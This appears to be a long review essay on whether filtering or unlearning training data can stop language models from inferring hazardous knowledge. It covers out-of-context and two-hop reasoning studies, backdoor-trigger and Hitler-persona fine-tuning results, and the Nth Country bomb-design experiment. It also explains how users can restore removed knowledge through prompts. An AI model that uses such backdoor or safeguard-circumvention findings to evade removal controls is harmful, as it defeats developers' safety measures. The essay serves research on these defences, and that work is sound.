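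In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the location and function tasks on Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which takes little compute because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. With add-ons in all the layers that process text, the model learned the training task but showed almost no out-of-context reasoning about cities or functions. With an add-on in a single, well-chosen layer, it often succeeded, even with 3x + 2, the kind of compound function that had troubled GPT-3.5. The researchers think training one layer made the model less likely to fit the training set too closely. The result confirms that an open model can make such inferences, and shows that an apparently minor training choice can determine whether it does.

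### When the hidden value is the model's own character

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) asked whether models can also infer something about themselves. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the training data consisted of invented situations with a risky option and a safe one, but did not label them as such. One version of the model always picked the risky option and another always picked the safe one. When asked about itself afterwards, the first model said it was inclined to take risks. Evans adds that the training data, which concerned financial decisions, did not contain the word "risk". In another experiment in the paper, a model that had learned to write insecure code stated that its code was insecure.

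*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups this result with the one about hidden cities, because in both the model infers a pattern common to many training examples. A cautious person might also make a single risky choice, so a taste for risk is evident only from the whole series.

Betley, Cocola and colleagues (December 2025), in *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, came closer to showing how harmless facts can become hazardous in combination. They fine-tuned a model on individually harmless biographical details that together match Adolf Hitler, and the model took on his persona. In a more benign experiment, a model that had learned to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to behave in other contexts as if it lived in the nineteenth century.

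The Hitler result shows that harmless documents can together produce dangerous behaviour, but it provides little evidence on whether they can supply dangerous knowledge that a developer has removed. The model had presumably seen Hitler's biography many times in pretraining, so the innocuous details taught it nothing new about him. They led it to adopt his character out of the many it could already imitate.

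Models also do not always draw the conclusion a person might expect. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to name favourite sports teams from the American South, and another to name favourites from coastal states. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both changed their answers to political questions, but in much the same way and without a clear lean to either side.

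Terry suspects that the data may have taught the models to express opinions, which the original model usually disclaimed, or may have made the models less coherent. Each set had only about a hundred examples. None of the nine test questions asked where the model's favourite teams came from, so the experiment cannot distinguish a model that did not infer the region from one that inferred it but drew no political conclusion. Drawing no political conclusion would hardly be a failure, since liking a team from Georgia is weak evidence about anyone's views on abortion.

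How far such a change spreads may be more predictable than these cases suggest. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five open models on unsafe answers in one field, such as medicine, and measured how often they then gave unsafe answers in others, such as home repairs. Let p be the rate in the field they trained on and q the rate in another. After converting both with Φ⁻¹, which turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, they found a nearly straight line:

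Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p)

For each pair of fields, roughly the same α and β fitted models of different makes and sizes. Changing the learning rate or the length of training moved a model along the same line, but changing which layers were trained altered the slope. The slope from medicine to home repairs was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. Predicting a model's rates from a line fitted to the other four models worked well for sycophantic behaviour and noticeably less well for unsafe answers. The unsafe answers in this training data are openly unsafe, so an ordinary filter could catch them. It is not yet known whether the same pattern holds when each training example is harmless on its own.

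Subliminal learning can look similar to this kind of inference. Mukherjee and colleagues describe it as the transfer of behaviour through number sequences that another model has generated. In both cases a model learns something that its training data doesn't state, but the content of the Locations documents implies Paris. A geographer or a model of a different make could work out the city from the same tables, even if they were reworded or converted from kilometres to miles. The number sequences contain no meaningful information about the trait of the model that generated them, so a person who studied all of them together could not infer it.

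A developer would need different precautions against inference from scattered documents and against subliminal learning. Reading the documents together could, in principle, reveal what they jointly imply. For subliminal learning, the developer would have to know where the data came from and what the model that generated it was like, because reading the data would not help.

### What fine-tuning adds to the model

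Wang and colleagues also looked for the mechanism. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activations, and each layer adds to those numbers. A LoRA add-on changes what a layer adds, and in principle it can do so differently for every token.

Researchers trained an add-on at one layer of a model and recorded how it changed the activations at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all 40 changes, treated as vectors, lay along the same line. Fine-tuning had in effect taught the model to add one fixed direction to its activations, whatever the text was about. This kind of addition is called a steering vector.

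To check that this vector was responsible for the inference, they extracted it from the add-on and added it to the original model, with no other change. This reproduced part of the effect, and in the early layers it matched the add-on, though less consistently. They also trained a single vector from scratch, which worked as well as the LoRA add-on or better on the risk, location and function tasks. For cities and functions, they applied it only where the code name appeared in the text.

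One proposed explanation is that the original model already represents the concept, such as Tokyo or a preference for risk, and that other parts of the model already use this representation to answer questions. Fine-tuning on distances to a code-named city produces a vector that pushes the activations for the code name towards the representation of the real city. This improves the model's predictions of distances and also its answers about the city's country and food, because the model could already use that representation to answer such questions.

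Part of the evidence comes from translating the vector back into words. For a model that had learned to play safe, the closest words included "cautious", "lowering" and terms for reduction in Chinese, Japanese and Russian, although "clarinet" was also among the top ten. The vectors for the other tasks yielded nothing readable. The learned vectors also had little in common with the difference between the activations of the real name and those of the code name, which suggests that fine-tuning does not simply give the code name the real name's activations. They also varied a good deal between training runs with different random starts. Apparently many different vectors can push a model towards the same concept.

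In their backdoor experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The model followed the trigger almost perfectly but was worse than the untrained model at reporting it, so the experiment did not reproduce Betley and colleagues' finding that models can report having such a trigger. A steering vector also produced the conditional behaviour, which is surprising because the vector is the same whether or not the trigger is present. Wang and colleagues have preliminary evidence that the vector changes what the model attends to, so that the trigger has an effect it would not otherwise have.

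If this explanation is right, the model learns from thousands of scattered distances only to link a new name to a concept it already had, which is less than the experiment first seems to show. GPT-3.5 had read about Paris in countless documents during pretraining. A developer worried about a hazard would have removed the documents about it, and the model would then have to infer from the remaining hints a concept it may never have formed. The result for x + 883 weakens this objection somewhat, because the model can hardly have stored a separate concept for every such function and must have been able to build the function from familiar parts. Many hazardous conclusions are also combinations of familiar parts.

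### True and false conclusions from the same process

A model may fill gaps in its training data wrongly. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that correct and false conclusions come from the same process. They divided invented people into five groups and gave each group a city and a language. The model learned everyone's city but the language of only one person in five. They tested whether a model that learned that Raul lives in Paris, and that other people in Paris speak French, would conclude that Raul speaks French. Then they replaced the true pairs with false or arbitrary ones, matching Paris with Japanese, countries with programming languages, professions with colours, and sports with types of music.

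They scored each model by where it ranked the expected answer among ten candidates, with 0 for first place. With the true pairs, five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters averaged between 0.00 and 0.13, almost perfect. With the other pairs, the averages ran from 0.15 to 4.55. A model that had learned only that the answer was one of the five languages would average 2, so some of these results show little or no learning of the false rule. In most cases, however, the models learned it, sometimes from as few as four people per group.

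For their theoretical analysis, Huang and colleagues studied a much simpler, single-layer model. It uses two matrices (tables of numbers) in sequence, one that extracts information from a token and one that turns it into a prediction. The model reached the conclusion about the new person when training adjusted the two matrices separately, as in real models. When the researchers merged them into one matrix before training, the model learned the facts but not the conclusion, even though the merged version can represent the same solutions.

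They attribute the difference to the training method. Many settings of the two matrices fit the training data equally well, and gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting parameters step by step, tends to find settings where the product of the matrices has a small nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure the strength of each independent pattern in it. A table with one strong pattern has a lower nuclear norm than a similar table with two.

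A toy table, much simpler than their model, illustrates what this preference does:

| | Lives in Paris | Speaks French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

The training data fix three entries and leave x open. If x is 0, the singular values are about 1.62 and 0.62, which add up to 2.24. If x is 1, the two rows are identical, so the only nonzero singular value is 2. A method that picks the smaller sum therefore predicts that Raul speaks French. The calculation doesn't depend on what the columns mean, so if "codes in Java" replaced "speaks French", the method would predict that everyone who lives in Paris codes in Java.

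In their model, whether this happens depends only on the proportion of people for whom the training data include both the fact and its implication. Other factors affect larger language models, and their background knowledge probably explains why true pairs did better than arbitrary ones. Still, the analysis gives a reason to expect such inferences from ordinary training, even in models that aren't especially capable. It also suggests that some hazardous conclusions a model draws from scattered hints will be wrong, though that is little protection against a user who can test them.

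### Fine-tuning is not pretraining

Nearly all of this evidence comes from fine-tuning on datasets that researchers built for the purpose. In the location task, every document was about one of five hidden cities, with a fifth of the documents about each. In real training data, a hint would be one page among billions, most of them irrelevant, and the hints would differ in format, wording and the names they used.

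Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that realistic data, with its variety and many irrelevant documents, could make the inference harder, and suggest that the greater diversity of pretraining data might also help. They do not elaborate, but their results give this suggestion some support. Fine-tuning on one narrow task made the models worse at other tasks. After parity training, they often answered with a number when the question called for true or false, and some tests needed worked examples in the prompt to restore abilities the original model had. After the location task, models had trouble stating distances under 2,000 kilometres because the training data contained almost none. The failure of all-layer training on Gemma 3 may have the same cause, if overfitting is the right explanation for it. If narrow data is part of why the inference is unreliable, a mixed corpus should do better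 in that respect. The word vectors of Tshitoyan and colleagues, which picked out unstudied thermoelectric materials, were trained on ordinary abstracts, not text written for the experiment.

Scarcity seems the more serious difference, though, and diversity does not make up for it. Once a model links City 50337 to Paris, it can better predict thousands of its training documents, so training strongly favours the link. With three freight tables among trillions of tokens, the same discovery would improve the prediction of only three numbers. A model with limited capacity might do just as well by memorising or ignoring them. None of the experiments establishes how few observations are enough. Treutlein and colleagues say that they did not try to use as few as possible, and the four people per group in the study by Huang and colleagues were again part of a small, uniform collection.

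The mixture task also gives reason for caution. It was the only task without a name to which the models could attach the inference, and they did poorly on it even though every document followed a fixed format, which the researchers acknowledge may itself have served as a label. Hints in a real corpus would often share neither a name nor a format.

The amount of evidence varies from fact to fact, however. Only a few pages may reflect the location of one warehouse, but a basic regularity in chemistry or biology shows up in thousands of papers, textbooks and laboratory protocols, under fairly standard names. Learning that regularity would improve a model's predictions a good deal, just as learning where City 50337 was improved GPT-3.5's.

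## Conclusions drawn from a few separately stated facts

Training pushes a model much less towards deducing a conclusion from separate facts than towards learning a regularity that thousands of documents reflect. Two pages may each state one premise, but connecting the premises would hardly help the model predict either page. The model may therefore learn both premises and not combine them until someone asks a question that needs both.

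Evans gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. She was born in 1989, and that year's winner was the Spanish novelist Camilo José Cela. This is a two-hop question, one that requires combining two separately learned facts. The item that links them, here 1989, is called the bridge. Evans thinks a model has probably not memorised the answer, which seems right, since few pages are likely to mention both the singer and the novelist.

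### Where the facts can meet

A model can combine such facts in four places:

- In training. The parameters come to contain the conclusion before anyone asks for it, as probably happened when GPT-3.5 learned that City 50337 was Paris.
- In a forward pass, the single run through the model's layers that produces the next token. The model retrieves 1989 internally, uses it to retrieve Cela, and writes only the name.
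- In written reasoning. The model first writes that Swift was born in 1989, then that Cela won in 1989.
- In the prompt. A user or a search tool supplies one or both of the facts when the model is in use.

When a model combines the facts during training or in a forward pass, it leaves no text to read. This is also harder to demonstrate than when the model combines them in written reasoning.

### Shortcuts

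Asking a model two-hop questions about real people and having it answer immediately is an imperfect test of whether it can combine facts, because it may reach the right answer by a shortcut. For example, if asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model might correctly answer the United States because she is American, without ever retrieving 1984. A model may also have seen the question's subject and its answer on the same page.

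Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, note that it is hard to search a pretraining corpus well enough to rule out memorised answers. They also cite an analysis of the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, which found real two-hop reasoning alongside shortcuts.

A conclusion is easier for a developer to remove when the model reached it by a shortcut through a page that connects the two ends of the inference, because the developer can find and delete that page. If the model instead combined two facts that no page connects, there is no such page to delete.

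### Two invented facts

To avoid shortcuts, Balesni and colleagues invented 693 chains of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They fine-tuned models on questions and answers about each fact, phrased 30 ways. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question, such as where Russ's spouse was born, answered both directly and in steps, so that the models could learn to combine facts. The other 243 chains appeared in training only as single facts and were used for testing.

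The researchers tested Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. All four learned the single facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, but they performed at chance when they had to answer directly. For the two open models, the researchers could also check the probability of the right answer, which was about the same as that of an answer taken at random from another question.

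The group then tried to repair this. A model passes through its layers once, in order, so it has to look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than Hay's birthplace. If training scattered facts evenly over the layers, they would be in the right order about half the time, and accuracy should be around 50% rather than zero. The researchers still forced the right order by training the first facts into the early layers of Llama 3 and the second facts into the middle ones. They also added, in a separate attempt, a training signal that pushed the model's activations towards "Hay" when it read "Russ's spouse". Neither method helped. The extra signal worked on the chains used in training but not on new ones.

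Llama 3 did answer some two-hop questions directly when the two facts always appeared in the same training document, in the logical order. This may also be a shortcut, because the model learns to associate Russ with Showing when it trains on a document that mentions Russ and later Showing.

Zhao et al., in *From Style to Facts*, likewise found that models struggle to use fine-tuned knowledge in multi-step reasoning, even after training on similar examples. They also found that question-and-answer data gives more usable knowledge than ordinary documents. Balesni and colleagues used questions and answers, so the failure they observed occurred in the more favourable format.

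### One invented fact and one natural one

Balesni and colleagues got a different result when they invented only the first fact. One of their 17 small datasets assigned favourite programming languages to fictional people, such as Scala to Nadia Hassan-Virtanen. Llama 3 had already learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. The researchers then asked directly who created Nadia's favourite language, and asked similar questions for the other datasets.

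The model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the natural ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions. It could hardly have answered a question without knowing its second fact, so it answered roughly a third of those within its reach. No page connects Nadia with Odersky, which rules out shortcuts. The researchers conclude that language models can certainly combine facts without writing out the steps. They could not explain why this works with one invented fact but not with two. Learning rate, length of training and the number of phrasings did not account for the difference.

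If a filter leaves the premises of a real hazard in the corpus, the model learns them in pretraining from varied text. That makes them more like the creator of Scala than Hay's birthplace, so the 20% figure is probably the better guide, though it comes from a small 2024 model.

### Recent models

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested larger models using only natural facts. His questions avoid shortcuts by linking facts that nobody would have reason to mention together. Each starts from a number, such as an element's atomic number or a person's age at death, and uses it to pick something from a list. For example, one question is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium (37). Greenblatt chose the question types so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

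He also tried adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler. The numbers contain nothing about the problem, but the model computes at every token, so it can do more computation before it must answer. Repeating the question several times had a similar effect.

| Model | Two-hop, no filler | Two-hop, filler | Three-hop, no filler | Three-hop, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
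| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4, a much older model, got 9.7% of the two-hop and 3.9% of the three-hop questions right. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. If each additional link succeeded 60% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro would get about 36% of three-hop questions right, close to its actual score, and about 22% of four-hop questions. Its near-chance score on four-hop questions suggests that models can silently chain only a limited number of facts, rather than just becoming less reliable with each link.

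Gemini's figures are less certain because Google does not let users turn off the model's written reasoning. To work around this, Greenblatt supplied the beginning of each answer himself and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. He may still have missed some hidden reasoning, but he puts the chance that this greatly inflated the results at a bit under 10%, partly because he capped answers at 20 tokens and because the four-hop scores stayed so low.

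One of his examples comes from a prediction made in January 2023 that models would keep struggling with such questions. The question is which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Euler died at 76 and a cube has six faces, so the answer is lead, number 82. Gemini 3 Pro got this right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without. Both Claude models got it wrong in all 128 attempts.

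How well known the facts are also seems to matter. When Greenblatt used a subset of facts he thought more prominent, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, though Gemini's fell slightly. A reader of his post doubted that the test corresponds to any real danger, since the facts needed for something harmful would usually have appeared together somewhere. Greenblatt agreed that such facts would be much more closely associated than the ones in his chains. Silent inference is therefore probably easier for hazards that arise from combining facts than his scores suggest, because those facts usually come from neighbouring subjects rather than unrelated ones such as rubidium and the Nobel Prize.

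### When silent combination fails

To combine facts without writing out the steps, a model needs to have learned each fact in the right direction. In 2023, Evans and others reported that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", which they called the reversal curse. A model that has learned that Hay was born in Showing can give Hay's birthplace, but may be unable to say who was born in Showing. Balesni and colleagues point out that researchers have seen the reversal curse in models pretrained on natural text as well as in models trained on invented facts, so it is not limited to fine-tuning.

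The reversal curse would protect against hazards only for facts that appear in a few documents and always in the same order. Dangerous questions often reverse the order of the source text. A chemist's page describes what a substance does, whereas a person with bad intentions starts from the effect and wants the substance. But text about anything widely studied contains the same fact in both directions.

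Other conditions concern where a model stores a fact. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned OLMo-7b, an open model, on new facts that served as either the first or the second link in a two-step inference. To test the first link, they taught the model that John Doe lives in Tokyo, and it had to work out which language people in his city speak. To test the second, they taught it that John Doe is mayor of Tokyo, and it had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. In both cases, the right answer moved up the model's ranking of possible answers, although the model was trained only on the facts. This happened reliably only at certain learning rates.

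Tracing the lookups inside the model showed that it retrieved first links in its early and middle layers and second links in its late ones. Fine-tuning only the early layers let the model use the new fact as a first link but not as a second, and fine-tuning only the late layers had the reverse effect. Ordinary fine-tuning stored the fact in both sets of layers.

Feng and colleagues also propose that a model acquires this ability during pretraining, when it encounters implications of facts it has already learned and learns to use the stored facts to predict them. If that is right, the order of the training data should matter, and they report that it does. OLMo-7b and three other models of similar size failed to combine facts when all the facts came after their implications. Presumably a model that encounters an implication first has no stored fact to use, so it can only memorise the implication.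 An ordinary corpus repeats common facts so often that at least some of their implications should come after them.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained small models from scratch on an invented world of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. The training data also included conclusions from pairs of facts, of the kind "Barack's wife was born in 1964", with about seven such conclusions for each individual fact. After about 14,000 training steps, the model had fitted its training data almost perfectly but correctly answered at most 9.2% of new questions that required combining two facts. It approached 100% only after about fifty times as much training, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

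Five percent of the single facts were not used in any conclusion in the training data. The model learned these facts too, but never combined them, even after 2 million steps. Wang's group again attributes this to the layers. The model retrieves second links in its upper layers, and nothing in training causes a fact to be stored there unless it has served as a second link in some example. The same models did generalise when the task was to compare two entities, where presumably neither lookup has to wait for the other.

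This account would explain why models fail to combine two invented facts. The model had never used Hay's birthplace as a second link, but it had probably used the creator of Scala as one many times in pretraining. The account does not explain why Balesni and colleagues found no improvement when they trained the second facts into later layers, or why Feng and colleagues had some success with new second links. Grokking also seems unnecessary. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, a 2026 study of models that reuse the same parameters in several layers, found that models can develop the circuit for combining facts without grokking, and can grok without developing it.

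*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) separates "active" facts, which a model can use for further inference, from "inert" ones, which it can recall but not build on in a given task. How well a simple linear method could read a fact from the model's activations before fine-tuning was a better predictor of whether the fact would be active than how well the model could recall it. Recall tests may therefore be a poor way to judge which premises a model can combine without writing out its reasoning.

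If the explanation from grokking is roughly right, deleting the documents that state hazardous conclusions also helps by removing examples of the premises being used together, which gives the model less practice at combining them. This benefit is uncertain, though, because the same premises usually support many harmless conclusions too.

### Recognising a cause from its effects

Two-hop questions name the starting point of the chain. *Out-of-Context Abduction* tested models without that help, using three fictitious chatbots. Pangolin answers everything in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers that described the chatbots but included no examples of their replies. They then put examples of one chatbot's replies into the prompt, as if the model had written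 them, and asked the model its name.

GPT-4o already identified itself as Pangolin 49% of the time with no examples, and this rose to at least 84% after one or more German replies. It did not identify the other two, and seeing vowel words made it less likely to answer Axolotl. GPT-4o mini identified none of the three. Both models were better at describing the behaviour than at matching it to the right name.

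In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the models in seven rounds on replies with a growing share of vowel words. The GPT-4o that had learned the descriptions reached 50% vowel words after four rounds, while a copy that had not learned them took all seven. So the descriptions helped it pick up the behaviour, but they did not clearly lead it to use the name. It called itself Axolotl more often up to the second round, then less and less often, and from the sixth round less often than before the first. The researchers suggest it may have been forgetting the earlier training.

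This is weaker evidence than the two-hop results, with one success out of six. But the inference it tests would matter for misuse, because a person who has observed an effect often does not know the name of its cause, and in this setting the model has to recall that name.

### Written reasoning

Most of these obstacles disappear once a model can write out its steps. Balesni and colleagues suspect that reasoning without written steps fails at the entity that links the two facts. While learning that Russ is married to Hay, a model learns to produce "Hay" as an output. To find Hay's birthplace, it needs "Hay" as an input, and the internal representation that suits one role may not suit the other. If the model writes the name down, it can read it as ordinary text, and it has already learned to answer the remaining question directly.

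With written reasoning, a model only needs to recall each premise when asked for it. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled 99.7% of the single facts in Greenblatt's test and, when allowed to reason, answered 96.8% of the full questions correctly, including the four-hop questions that every model failed without reasoning. It no longer seems to matter much which layers store the premises or whether they have served as links before. The reversal curse remains a partial exception, because a model that cannot recall a fact in one direction may not be able to do so in writing either.

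These tests are easier in one respect than inferring a hazard, because the model can tell from the question which facts to look up. Someone who asks how to achieve a harmful effect that no document explains cannot name the link between the facts, so the model has to find it among everything it knows. This search made Swanson's work difficult, and a near-perfect score on questions that already specify the link is little evidence that a model can do it. Written reasoning also helps with the search, since a model can propose a link, examine it and try another.

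Written reasoning should be most effective in mathematics, because textbooks contain the premises and a proof needs no laboratory. If a model can prove a theorem from those premises, a forget set could prevent it only by removing some of the mathematics the theorem depends on.

Most chemical and biological conclusions depend on measurements, and reasoning cannot replace a measurement that nobody has made. But when the published measurements are sufficient, there is no obvious reason a written chain of reasoning must stop at two or three steps.

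### Facts supplied in the prompt

A model can draw a conclusion without having learned all the premises, because a user can supply the missing ones in the prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that even exact unlearning cannot stop a model from using knowledge supplied this way.

They distinguish basic facts, which they call axioms, from theorems, which the axioms define. In their example, something with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped thing that gallops is a zebra. Suppose a developer wants a model that cannot reason about tigers and removes the concept perfectly. The model still has "big" and "striped", because it needs them for zebras, and it still has "cat". A user who describes a big striped cat in the prompt has given the concept back. If M is the original model, M̂ the unlearned one and X̂ the questions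 about what the developer removed, then

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

A better unlearning method would not help, because the argument applies even to a model whose training data never mentioned tigers. In the more serious example, a user asks about a substance with certain properties, and the model has lost the word "bomb" but retains its knowledge of chemistry.

Shumailov and colleagues give examples but no experiments, and they accept that models cannot solve every task from a description alone. The two-hop studies offer some support for their argument. With no fine-tuning, Llama 3 could directly combine two invented facts when both were in the prompt, among ten other chains. When Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 the relevant tables and repeated the problem, it correctly answered all two-hop and three-hop questions and over 75% of four-hop questions, without written reasoning. Open-book tests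 of models trained on filtered data measure the same ability on realistic material.

The argument seems right, but how much it matters depends on what the user has to supply. If a one-line description is enough, the model has derived nearly everything from what it retained, and the developer left too many premises in place. If the user has to paste in the documents that the developer deleted, the model may add little beyond what a competent reader could infer from them. Deleting them still helps in that case, because the user must first find them, but it helps less when the model can search the web and fetch them itself.

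Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs, and that these filters also have limits. They add that a refusal can reveal information, since a user who is denied a particular recipe can infer that it is worth having.

### What removal can reach

If a developer filters enough of the premises before pretraining, the model cannot draw the conclusion in training. Unlearning removes the premises after training, when the parameters may already contain the conclusion, as they did with the identity of City 50337. A method that adjusts the parameters to forget the premises may leave the conclusion in place, but exact unlearning would remove it.

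Combining facts silently in a forward pass is the most fragile of the four. Removing either fact from a two-hop chain breaks it unless the model knows another route, and the experiments on invented facts suggest that a model can know a fact and still fail to use it as a link.

Developers have to do more to block a hazardous conclusion when the model can reason in writing. Every route to the conclusion must depend on at least one premise that the model can neither recall nor work out from other things it knows, because a model that has difficulty using a premise silently can still use it in writing.

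When a user supplies facts in the prompt, removing documents from the training data can only increase the number of facts the user has to supply. Preventing the model from using those facts requires controls on prompts, search tools and outputs.

The difference between combining facts silently and in writing also matters when testing whether removal has worked. Many tests ask for an immediate answer, often to a multiple-choice question. On such a test, a model could miss a conclusion that it would reach if it first wrote out three sentences of reasoning.

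## Dangerous know-how assembled from harmless sources

The identity of City 50337 and the birthplace of Russ's spouse are facts, and a model that can state them has learned them. Causing serious harm usually also takes know-how, the ability to get something done. Someone has know-how only if their attempts tend to succeed, so a person who has memorised every instruction in a baking book but keeps baking flat loaves doesn't have it.

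Documents can convey part of this ability as a procedure that anyone can copy out. The rest is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people acquire by practice and that written instructions do not convey. A harpsichord maker can write down how thick a soundboard should be, but will find it much harder to describe how a good one sounds when tapped.

### The work of assembly

Someone who builds a harpsichord from separate books on timber, strings and plectra has a good deal to do besides reading them.

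| Kind of work | What the harpsichord builder does |
|---|---|
| Finding the parts | Picks out three useful books from a library full of books on wood, wire and music |
| Judging them | Decides which author to believe when two recommend different woods |
| Ordering the steps | Works out that the soundboard has to go in before the strings |
| Filling gaps | Works out how to stop the case from warping, which each author leaves to the others |
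| Carrying out the steps | Saws, glues, strings and tunes |

A text-trained model should be best at finding the parts, because it has read far more than any person and, as Greenblatt's test showed, can recall single facts almost perfectly. Ordering the steps mostly takes reasoning about what each one requires, which a model can do in writing. Judging sources and filling gaps are harder, because the documents may disagree or leave something out, and sometimes only an experiment can settle the matter. A model can propose an answer and coach a person through sawing or gluing, but the person has to do the work and test the answer. Computer security is an exception, because a model with access to a computer can test its own attempts.

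Errors also do more damage in a procedure than in a collection of facts, because they compound. Suppose a procedure has ten steps, any mistake ruins the result, and a beginner gets each step right 80% of the time. The beginner then succeeds in about 11% of attempts. Advice that raises the 80% to 85% almost doubles the success rate, to 20%. Finding out which step went wrong helps even more, because the beginner can then repeat that step instead of starting again.

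### A bomb design from the open literature

In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began a secret project to find out whether a country could design a bomb without classified information. The laboratory called it the Nth Country Experiment, after the "Nth country" that officials worried would be next to acquire nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that collects declassified documents, has published the surviving records, with large parts blacked out.

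The laboratory gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They had to design a weapon that a small nation could build in small numbers and that would significantly affect its foreign relations. They could use the laboratory's computers but could read only unclassified material. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because an expert's facial expression might have told them whether they were on the right track. In effect, this rule denied them help with judging their sources and ideas, which is probably the most valuable help an expert can give.

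The work took three years instead of the planned one. The physicists drew on the literature published since 1945 on explosives, shock waves, nuclear physics and reactors, on unclassified reports in the laboratory's library, and on a 1960 report on arms control. They chose the harder of the two kinds of bomb the United States used in 1945, partly because they found the problem more interesting, and acknowledged that they could have finished the other much sooner. Two reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, remarked that a real Nth country's government might care more about quick results. The task therefore probably required less than three years.

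Nobody built the bomb, but in April 1967 the design underwent a test described in the records as hypothetical. Dobson and Selden spent the following months briefing officials without knowing the result. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at the laboratory, eventually told them the explosion would have been on the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima. The evidence that the design would have worked is therefore the judgement of experts with access to real designs. That is a demanding standard, but outsiders cannot check the judgement because the technical conclusions are still secret.

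The experiment shows that the open literature of the 1960s was enough for these particular readers to reach a dangerous conclusion. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it. The laboratory selected its staff strictly and its postdoctoral researchers more strictly still, and he put the three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also had the advantage of knowing that a bomb was possible, which the scientists of the wartime Manhattan Project had not been sure of. That knowledge is a premise too, and no developer could plausibly remove it from a model's training data.

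It is less certain that the physicists used only harmless sources. Their report has an appendix on what they already knew about nuclear weapons and on possible security leaks, both at the laboratory and in the open literature. The government has withheld the details, so it remains possible that a hint from the laboratory, or a published passage that should have been secret, helped them.

Building a weapon also takes much more than a design. According to the National Security Archive, a machine shop could have made the device from the physicists' specifications, but their plan assumed a complex of laboratories, workshops and factories. The largest expense was producing the nuclear material. The report estimated that this would require a facility costing about $60 million, plus $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. Dobson and Selden needed about three person-years for the design.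 Selden, who went on to a career in weapons development, thought decades later that a terrorist group could build a bomb, but only if it had a lot of technical skill and resources.

When government reviewers released the report, they also removed every discussion of the unclassified publications that the physicists had consulted, including the bibliography. Anyone could read those publications in a library, but a list of the useful ones would have saved a reader the work of finding and judging them, which had taken up part of the three years. The same should hold for a training corpus, where a reading list or review article that gathers the relevant harmless documents may help a reader more than any one of them. A filter that looks for dangerous content would have no particular reason to remove it.

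### An article on the hydrogen bomb

The physicists had written that they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing it. In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, commissioned the freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about nuclear weapons secrecy. Morland had no security clearance and worked from public sources and interviews. By the end of February 1979 he had finished an article that described how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine sent it to the Department of Energy to have the technical details checked. The department replied that a significant part of the article was secret and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

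The government argued that it could suppress even information from public sources if compiling it created a grave and immediate danger. Officials use similar reasoning when they classify compilations of unclassified material. The magazine replied that the article contained only what any diligent person could find.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) sided with the government on two grounds. He found that Morland's article contained concepts vital to the hydrogen bomb that he could not find in public sources. He also thought that, even where the information was public, the court had to consider the skill Morland had needed to tell relevant information from irrelevant and to ask the right questions or guess correctly. According to his findings, the public literature suggested several possible designs for a hydrogen bomb, but none of it correctly described the American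 type.

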